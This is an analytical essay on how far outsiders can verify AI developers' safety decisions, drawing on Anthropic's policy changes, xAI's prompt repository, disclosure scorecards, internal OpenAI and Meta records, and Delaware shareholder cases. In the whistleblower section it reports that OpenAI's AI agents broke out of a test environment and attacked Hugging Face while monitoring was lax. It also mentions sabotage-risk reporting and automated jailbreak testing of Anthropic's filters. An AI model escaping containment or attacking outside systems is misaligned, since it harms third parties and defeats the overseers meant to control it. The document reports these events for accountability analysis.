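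The argument about weapons has a weak step, because the small number of possible thieves does not limit how many people could end up misusing the model. A single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a permanent copy without safeguards, whereas a company can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic may have considered such a leak and thought it very unlikely, but the change log contains no estimate.

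Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3 protections. Outsiders know the order of these events but can't tell the reason for it. The security team may have warned that it could not meet the old standard in time for the launch, or someone preparing for the launch may have noticed that the footnote demanded more than the threat justified. Anthropic's published explanation is compatible with both. Internal emails, drafts or a dissenting memo might show which is true, but none are public.

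### Version 3 and the promise to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 ended that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

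Anthropic cites a collective action problem as its reason. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one company pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace. The paused company also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

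Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own, it will delay until it at least matches them. The company adds that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

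The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some reviewers on the index's panel strongly objected to Anthropic's retreat, and one wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." The panel noted similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argued that if each developer's caution depends on the others', the result is a race to the bottom. The institute recommends that Anthropic restore the commitment.

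In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks appropriate, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where its conditional promises don't apply. But an auditor cannot check compliance with provisions that permit a pause without requiring one. Even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would do little good, the change from version 2.2 to version 3 makes its conduct harder to verify. Outsiders already had the difficult task of determining whether adequate safeguards were in place, and now they must also find out what Anthropic privately knew about its competitors' unreleased models.

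When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it also promised measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now has to publish a risk report every three to six months and keep a public list of safety goals. The old policy had reports on capabilities and safeguards, but the new reports must also explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and discuss notable departures from the safeguards described in the last report.

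Anthropic's own notes raise a question about the timing of version 3.0. Two weeks before it took effect, the company wrote that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to produce a formal case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

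Version 3.4 contains no threshold for entry-level research. The closest threshold applies when models could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or when AI has plausibly helped double the pace of progress. Anthropic explains that it found detailed lists of required controls too rigid for future models. Risk reports must cover dangerous goals in any case. The published record does not show whether the approaching threshold also sped up the rewrite.

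The remaining threshold affects how much outsiders can verify because it helps determine when Anthropic must get an outside review. The company must get one only if the Trust asks for it, or if a risk report covers a model above the threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to assess its conclusions. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other factors kept overall progress steady. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to identify runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may simply continue. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but the change may also delay mandatory outside review, an effect Anthropic does not discuss in the change log.

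The same update narrowed an internal check. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who held regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. It cites the sensitivity of some material and its own growth. That still leaves a lot of potential whistleblowers, and the company relies on them to object if the public version omits something important.

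Anthropic also grades its own progress on its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from February 2026 to find ways past its own filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic reports that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties it had run from April to September. The page preserves the original wording and deadline, so readers can check that Anthropic did not lower the target afterwards, but they still have to trust the comparison, which Anthropic designed, ran and judged.

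Anthropic promises to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review will not cover outcomes, and Anthropic does not promise in the policy to publish the result, so the review may benefit the board more than anyone outside the company.

### What xAI's repository records

On 14 May 2025, the day Anthropic changed its footnote, someone at xAI altered the system prompt for Grok's account on X. A system prompt is the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user's messages. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to Toolkitly (2025), a site that tracks software updates, xAI said the change was made at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and was unauthorised. The company promised to strengthen its review of changes, have a team monitor Grok around the clock and publish Grok's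 prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (techyes) reports that the company soon posted them and said it would continue to do so.

GitHub uses Git, which links saved changes, called commits, in a hash chain. Anyone who downloaded the repository in May can therefore detect if xAI later rewrites the history up to that point. Git also shows exactly which words changed and attaches a name, a time and a message to each commit. The person making the commit can set the name and the time, so these are weaker evidence than a timestamp from an independent source.

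In a forum thread started by isaacfrond, *X Reveals Grok System Prompt*, one user pointed out that the repository, created after the disputed May instructions, contained a single commit, so nobody could see those instructions or what came before them. The same user noted that a public repository doesn't guarantee that its owner runs the same text. That concern was speculation at the time, but an incident two months later supported it.

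In July 2025, Grok started posting antisemitic tropes. xAI published an explanation that partly blamed instructions in the system prompt, including a line that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, looked for that line in the history of the published prompts and didn't find it, so the public record was missing instructions that, by xAI's own account, Grok had been running on.

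Willison attributed the gap to xAI updating the repository by hand, and urged the company to publish each new prompt there automatically. This would prevent errors caused by forgetting to update the repository, but someone could still insert text at a later stage. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the published files as templates that software fills in before the model receives them, so even a current and accurate file may not be the complete prompt.

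Of the five questions, the repository does reasonably well on authenticity but fails on completeness, because it never contained the missing line. Outsiders discovered the omission only because xAI quoted the line in its explanation. If xAI had blamed a bug without giving details, the published history would have looked orderly.

A published prompt also doesn't show whether anyone reviewed it. Review was arguably the more important of xAI's promises, given how the company had made changes. Willison quotes Igor Babuschkin of xAI as saying that an employee pushed through an earlier prompt change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation." To verify that this can no longer happen, an outsider would need to see approval records and the settings that block unapproved changes.

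It is unclear whether xAI still keeps the repository up to date. xAI's GitHub page listed it as public in October 2025, and SourcePulse still had an entry for it in May 2026, showing slightly more than 4,100 stars. Stars are users' bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than maintenance. A recent commit would be better evidence, though after July 2025 even that would not establish that Grok was using the new text.

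xAI turned to publication again in July 2026, when users discovered that its coding tool could upload whole folders of their files to the company's cloud storage. One person reported losing control of passwords and private photos this way. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, writes that xAI disabled the feature and released the tool's code within about a day. Publication is more useful here than with prompts, because the tool runs on the user's own computer. A cautious user can inspect the code and build the tool from it. But the same user has no way to check Musk's promise that the company would delete the uploaded data, since that happens on xAI's servers.

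### Scoring published disclosures

Two projects have scored what developers disclose, and both devote much attention to governance.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. Each company received between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A framework that didn't mention a criterion got 0% for it, and phrases like "we may consider" got lower marks than firm commitments. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two more checked the scores.

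Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding and comes from industries with decades of practice. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 51% overall and 75% in governance, where the median is 20%. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by copying commitments that their competitors have already published.

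The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. At Larkmoor, those gaps would mean that nobody outside the product team was clearly responsible for the decision to raise the threshold, and no separate unit would check afterwards how it was made.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Five companies answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

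| Developer | Governance in the written framework, Stelling and colleagues | Governance and accountability, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | C- |

The two columns have similar headings but measure different things. Stelling and colleagues scored only frameworks, and for Anthropic they used version 2.2, not version 3. Three of the institute's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. Google DeepMind wrote little about governance in its framework, but it gave the institute other material to grade.

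Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Even the highest-scoring companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating complaints and on checking that their whistleblowing systems work. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what former staff can say about the company.

In the separate area of safety frameworks, the reviewers looked at who can make decisions. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind for leaving decision-making authority unclear and having no audit mechanism. They found no board power over deployment decisions at Meta. They considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company had no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body.

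The projects are not fully independent checks on each other. The institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in their study. The institute also campaigns on the subject of its grades, although the outside panel sets them. In November 2026 the institute condemned Anthropic for racing to build AI that improves itself.

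The larger problem is that both projects score what companies write or report about themselves. A company with strong internal controls gets a low mark if its public document is thin, and a company can get a high mark for a detailed promise that it ignores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and note that outsiders can't tell them apart without independent audits. For example, they report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results.

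Disclosure can even lower a company's score. OpenAI was the only developer to tell the institute how its external testing related to internal use, and it revealed that this testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Reviewers reasonably criticised this. Other companies may do the same or worse, but reviewers could not mark them down for a practice they had not disclosed. On whistleblowing at the lowest-ranked companies, some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate, while others gave credit for the absence of reported retaliation, which could mean either that staff are content or that they are afraid to speak.

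### What publication is good for

The best argument for publishing these records is that they put a company's commitments in a fixed public text, so others can later hold the company to them. Publishing also takes little extra work, since a developer that takes its framework seriously needs to write it down anyway. Most of the criticism above depends on publication. Willison could search for the missing line because xAI had posted a history, and the index's reviewers could describe version 3 as a retreat because Anthropic had left the earlier promise online.

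Publication may also become more valuable as a framework starts to have consequences. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a November Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy ahead of its stock-market listing. An investor could read in the July text what the company had said it would do.

Laws can strengthen that effect by penalising companies that mislead the public about safety or break their own rules. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such penalties also give companies a reason to write vaguely. Many frameworks already rely on phrases such as "as appropriate", which make their commitments hard to break.

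xAI's framework became less specific between draft and final version. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework appeared in August without them. A draft binds nobody, and xAI may have had good technical reasons for the change. But readers can see the sequence only because the company published the draft, and a more guarded developer would have kept it private.

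How firm a commitment is also depends on the procedure for changing it. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning before a weaker rule applies. Stelling and colleagues argue that without change logs and reasons, observers struggle to tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Anthropic provides both, and with little effort it could also announce each change in advance and include the date the board approved it. It could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the board's minutes, so that an auditor could check years later that they had not been altered.

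## Internal records that came out at OpenAI and Meta

Developers' public change logs rarely include the drafts, objections and votes behind a decision. Some records of this kind have come out at OpenAI and Meta, although neither company chose to publish them. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought out some of them, and employees, journalists and a state attorney general made the rest public.

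### The safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) explained that the two firms had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment. They had set up the process in 2021, "well ahead of regulation", and had used it for several models, including GPT-4. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the company's safety practices in written testimony to the US Senate.

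Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, before the board approved it. A customer reading these statements would reasonably have assumed that the board reviewed GPT-4 before any member of the public used it.

Microsoft's account of the Indian tests changed over time. In February 2023, after Bing's chatbot had disturbing conversations with a journalist, the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may well have been true, but the statement left out the later test. Microsoft was quite open about experimenting on the public in general. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes a Microsoft vice president as saying, "You have to get it out and test it with people."

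In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told The New York Times that some colleagues believed Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 model into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied this, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said it was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article. After publication, Microsoft reversed itself and told the newspaper that it had tested an early form of GPT-4 in India without prior board review.

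Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, which is weak evidence by itself. Microsoft's admission is much stronger, because the company had nothing to gain from it. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified under oath that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the board evaluated it, according to CryptoRank. Campbell was not a neutral witness, having apparently been one of the twelve former employees who, Fortune (2025) reported, had asked to file a brief in the case a year earlier. But Campbell also testified that the model posed no major risk, which did not help Musk. The concern was that skipping a review for a harmless model could set a precedent for doing the same with a dangerous one.

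OpenAI's directors were apparently no better informed than outsiders. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told them in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India. The directors could dismiss Altman as chief executive, but they depended on him for the information they needed to use that power well.

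Toner made a broader version of this complaint in a 2024 podcast, saying that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", as Silicon UK reported. In a deposition shown at the trial, Toner also described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026). Proof that the safety board had approved a model would therefore be fairly weak evidence that the approval was sound.

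Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's new board, responded to the podcast for the company in a statement quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2024). He cited an independent review of the directors' decision to fire Altman in November 2023, which had concluded that the decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". That conclusion and Toner's account could both be true, because a director can lose trust in what an executive says about safety reviews without thinking that the product is dangerous. The conclusion also doesn't establish how many of the three enhancements the safety board had approved. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders could not check whether the investigators had looked into that.

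### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Shortly before the directors fired Altman, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and the safety board. The memo alleged that Altman had told Murati that the company's lawyers saw no need for the safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4, and that Kwon had not taken that view.

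The memo is a real document from the time, and Sutskever confirmed under oath in October 2025 that it was his. But the same deposition showed that he had known little about the matter. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, he said that the account and the supporting screenshots came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it", he testified, adding that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. As far as he could recall, he had never discussed with the other directors whether to interview the people named in the memo.

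In video testimony at the trial, a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth when he said the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the board, and she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). TokenFeed adds that Murati had contacted Kwon at the time and then made sure the model went through the board anyway.

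The memo and the testimony both come from Murati, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. A written opinion from Kwon, or the message in which Altman passed it on, would provide an independent check. Murati's "no" also leaves some room for a misunderstanding, since executives sometimes misinterpret legal advice as the answer they hoped for.

Altman's side used the trial mainly to attack Musk's motives. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner to challenge Altman's credibility, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and to control it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that OpenAI argued the lawsuit was an attempt to undermine a competitor to Musk's own AI company. That argument is a good reason to be wary of how Musk's lawyers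 chose their evidence, but it does not explain what Kwon told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo.

The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had sued over OpenAI's shift away from its non-profit mission, so the verdict did not settle who was right about the safety board.

If Murati's account is correct, GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed because one executive checked her boss's claim instead of accepting it. An auditor who later read the board's file would have found a proper review and no sign that anyone had tried to skip it. The only evidence of the attempt is in Murati's screenshots and the memories of the people involved.

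### Meta's written rules for chatbots

In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play, even with users who said they were children. Meta dismissed the newspaper's tests as manufactured and hypothetical. Outsiders could not check that response against Meta's published safety framework, because the framework covers catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

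Four months later, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained the rules Meta's staff were actually using. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) describes an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child but did not allow describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had considered where to set the limit. They also let a chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and write false stories about public figures if it added that the stories were untrue.

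Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist. Judged by who signed off, the review looks better than the one at the fictional Larkmoor, where the head of product approved his own proposal. An auditor with a checklist requiring sign-off from lawyers, policy staff and an ethics specialist could have marked every item as met. The record is good evidence both that a review took place and that it approved something harmful.

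A signature on a 200-page document doesn't show that the signer considered any particular example in it. The chief ethicist may have argued against the passage on children and lost, or may never have read it. To find out, an investigator would need the comments on earlier drafts, which the approved version does not contain.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. That could mean a broader rule already prohibited such conversations and the examples contradicted it by mistake. If so, several departments missed the contradiction. Meta did not release the revised document, so outsiders still had to take its word for the correction.

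Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and asked Meta for drafts of the rules and the names of the people who had approved them. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta, OpenAI, xAI and several other companies to provide information about how they test and monitor companion chatbots.

More detail came from New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against Meta. A court filing made public in January 2026 quoted internal messages from early 2024 in which child-safety staff objected to romantic chatbots involving minors. One employee wrote that colleagues had pushed for parental controls, and that the managers of the AI products had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents. The evidence about Zuckerberg is second-hand, like much of Sutskever's memo, and a message from Zuckerberg himself would be far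 more convincing. Still, unlike the approved rules, the filing gives outsiders a record of dissent and some indication of who made the final decision.

### How much these records can establish

Together, the records answer some of the five questions about each decision but leave others open.

| | GPT-4 test in India | GPT-4 Turbo | Meta's chatbot rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Microsoft admitted the test, but the board's own records are not public | Sutskever confirmed the memo under oath | Meta confirmed the document |
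| Completeness | Public accounts had left out the test | No published opinion from the general counsel | Drafts and comments missing; some objections emerged later |
| Authority | Microsoft could go ahead without the board | Unclear who could exempt a model | Approving departments known; final decision-maker disputed |
| Adherence | No: the test came before the review | Yes, by Murati's account | Unclear how closely the chatbots followed the rules |
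| Soundness | Low risk, in Campbell's view | Unknown | Poor: Meta withdrew the passages on children |

These records are informative largely because they were written for internal use, and a company has more reason to be vague when it writes for the public. Meta's rules had to be explicit because contractors needed to know how to judge a particular answer, and a vague promise to keep children safe would not have told them.

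Internal documents are not always neutral, though. Sutskever wrote his memo to persuade the directors, and testified that he thought they should fire Altman. It deserves the same caution as a lawyer's brief, even though he expected very few people to read it. He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". If important objections are sent this way, an audit trail built from the company's ordinary files will probably miss them.

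People who make records public also choose which ones to use, and litigants look for whatever helps their case. Before the Musk trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages, but these included only parts of the main witnesses' depositions (TechYes, 2026). The most widely shared exhibit, a text exchange during Altman's brief removal, had little to do with safety. Altman asked whether things were going well, and Murati replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

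Even a determined litigant can miss a document. Sutskever had written a second critical memo, about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At the deposition, Musk's lawyer complained that nobody had produced it, and Sutskever's lawyer answered that nobody had requested it. Shareholders have a formal right to inspect some company records, but they too have to know what to ask for.

Such records are much less useful for making decisions when they come out late. The public learned about the test in India roughly a year and a half after it happened, when GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year. The messages from Meta's child-safety staff became public after about two years. An insurer could still use them to price its next policy, but they came too late to protect the children who had used the chatbots in the meantime.

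These cases also cannot show how often safety reviews fail. Lawsuits and leaks tend to expose decisions that angered someone, so records of a safety board carefully reviewing an ordinary model are unlikely to reach a newspaper. A developer with no embarrassing leaks may have good procedures, or it may just have loyal staff and few lawsuits. Estimating a failure rate would require sampling from a complete list of decisions, including those nobody has complained about.

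### Employees who know what is missing

Employees can help establish whether records are complete because they may know that a particular record or decision exists. Kokotajlo could not prove that Microsoft had skipped the board's review, but he could tell a journalist which company, product and review to ask about. A general complaint about a reckless culture would have been easy to deny and hard to follow up.

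In June 2024, Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter in which eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Platformer suggested that this might explain why the public allegations by OpenAI staff seemed so thin. OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous terms, and it set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. The hotline may help managers find problems, but outsiders benefit from it only if the company shares what it hears.

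A more recent disclosure shows how useful a specific record can be. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by Business Standard, describes emails from months earlier in which two employees warned top executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

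Reporters saw the emails, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures is less certain because it comes from workers who spoke anonymously. Even without that claim, the emails make it harder for OpenAI to say that nobody had foreseen the problem. A regulator can now ask who read the warning, what evidence they had that the tests were safe, and whether the launch date decided the matter. The emails don't show whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. Finding that out would take a technical investigation.

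OpenAI was slow to disclose such incidents. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, write that it disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. The three work with whistleblowers and argue against self-regulation, so they are not neutral, but the order of disclosures is easy to check. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

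At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he was told that the company had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations."

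The public evidence doesn't settle this dispute. A developer has legitimate secrets, and an employee who passes on model weights or a customer's data should not escape discipline by calling it safety work. But an evaluator needs an employee who can say that a folder is incomplete or that a second team ran the same test and got a worse result. If that employee has to guess which answers the company will treat as a breach, they will tend to say less, and the evaluator will rely more on the records that managers selected.

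Protected reporting reduces this risk by giving employees someone they can lawfully report to and a remedy if the company retaliates. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers or violations of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. SB 53 does not list private evaluators as recipients, so someone in Korbak's position would have to rely on the evaluator's contract with the company or take the concern to a government office.

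## What shareholders learned from board minutes at Blue Bell and Boeing

Shareholders, unlike journalists or customers, have a legal right to inspect some of a company's internal records. In the United States, this right comes from the law of the state where the company is incorporated, which is Delaware for many large companies. Shareholders used it after a fatal food-poisoning outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell and after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. In both cases, much of their argument relied on what the board's minutes left out.

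### The right to inspect and the duty to oversee

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives shareholders a right to inspect company records. *Moran v. UNATION, Inc* (Wright, 2025), a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, explains that a shareholder must first send the company a written demand, under oath, for a proper purpose such as investigating possible mismanagement. The demand has to describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity. If the company refuses, or doesn't answer within five business days, the shareholder can sue for the records.

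A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing also needs a credible basis for suspecting it. McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands* describes a March 2026 ruling, in a case against Paramount, that news reports based on confidential sources can count towards a credible basis. Newspaper reports based on accounts from OpenAI employees might therefore help a shareholder obtain records that have not been leaked.

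Delaware courts strictly enforce the formal requirements for shareholders' records demands. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* describes how shareholders in FloSports failed to get the company's records. Their lawyer had emailed the first demand on behalf of an unnamed "group of investors", without an oath or proof that they owned shares. The company objected to the second demand because the shareholders had signed their sworn statements about two weeks before the lawyer signed the demand.

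Shareholders often want records so they can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or executives on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Because directors normally decide whom the company sues, the shareholders first have to show reason to doubt that a majority of the board could make that decision impartially.

Shareholders can claim that the directors failed in their duty of oversight. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and then to monitor it. They breach the duty if they set up no system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Carelessness or a system that works badly is not enough. The judge in the original case called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which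 to win.

### Blue Bell's minutes

Blue Bell recalled all its products in April 2015 because of listeria. Eight people had fallen ill, and three of them died. The company shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, requested the company's records under Section 220 and then sued. The Delaware Supreme Court's opinion, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), compares what managers knew with what the board's minutes contained.

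| Board meeting | What managers had learned | What the minutes contained |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2014 | Five positive listeria tests in 2013, and two positive laboratory results from the Oklahoma plant that month | Nothing about listeria |
| 29 April 2014 | More positive results from Oklahoma, and three tests for other bacteria far above the legal limit | Plant operations "discussed briefly", and a good report from the state environmental regulator |
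| 30 September 2014 | Repeated positive tests, ten over the whole year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 19 February 2015 | Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |
| 25 February 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall two days earlier | The first discussion of the problem |

The September entry records that managers told Blue Bell's board about the good result of an outside firm's sanitation audit. They did not tell the board about the positive tests from the company's outside laboratory. The audit may have been competent, but the directors heard only the favourable evidence, which should worry anyone who relies on audits.

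The Court of Chancery dismissed Marchand's suit. It noted that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, paid for outside audits and regularly briefed the board on operations, and concluded that Marchand was really complaining about how well the controls worked. The Supreme Court revived the suit because those measures operated at the management level, while the board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside for food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Strine wrote that managers probably mention some operational issue at every board meeting of any company, so the duty of oversight would mean nothing if that were enough to satisfy it.

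The directors also argued that federal and state inspectors visited the plants. But what Strine described as "nominal" compliance with food-safety law did not show that the board was monitoring anything. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's directors could not defend themselves simply by showing that staff had filed every legally required report.

The court also examined whether one director, W.J. Rankin, was independent. Marchand had to raise doubts about directors holding eight of the board's 15 votes, and the lower court had counted seven. The Supreme Court added Rankin, who had spent 28 years at the company and owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. Minutes list who attended and how they voted, but an outsider would not learn about ties like these from them.

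The court was deciding whether the case could go on, not whether the directors were liable, so it had to draw reasonable inferences in Marchand's favour. The parties later settled for $60 million.

### What the Boeing records contradicted

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing gave shareholders more than 44,000 internal documents under Section 220. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery let the shareholders' main claim against the directors proceed.

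The records supported the claim. Before the first crash, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee, which handled risk, concentrated on financial and compliance matters. Managers sometimes mentioned safety to the board, but nothing required them to. The directors did not discuss the crash together until more than three weeks after it happened, on an optional call. The shareholders argued that the crash was a warning the board had ignored, and Zurn found this plausible enough for the claim to go forward.

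Shareholders could also use the documents to check Boeing's public statements. In 2019, David Calhoun, then the lead director, told journalists that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane. These statements suggested that the board was closely involved, but the shareholders used the board's records to argue that both were false, and Zurn accepted this for the purposes of her ruling.

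The defendants settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the families of those who died. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety or a related field and to set up an ombudsman programme for employees' concerns. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

### What a court can infer from silence

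Minutes can leave out food safety because the board never discussed it, or because the secretary didn't write the discussion down. The Delaware courts' approach relies on the company's control of its own records, since a company facing a claim that its board ignored safety has every reason to produce any document showing otherwise. In a 2020 case about Kandi Technologies, an electric-vehicle company, the Court of Chancery held that if a company fails to produce a document it would be expected to have if an event had happened, the shareholder is entitled to infer that the event didn't happen.

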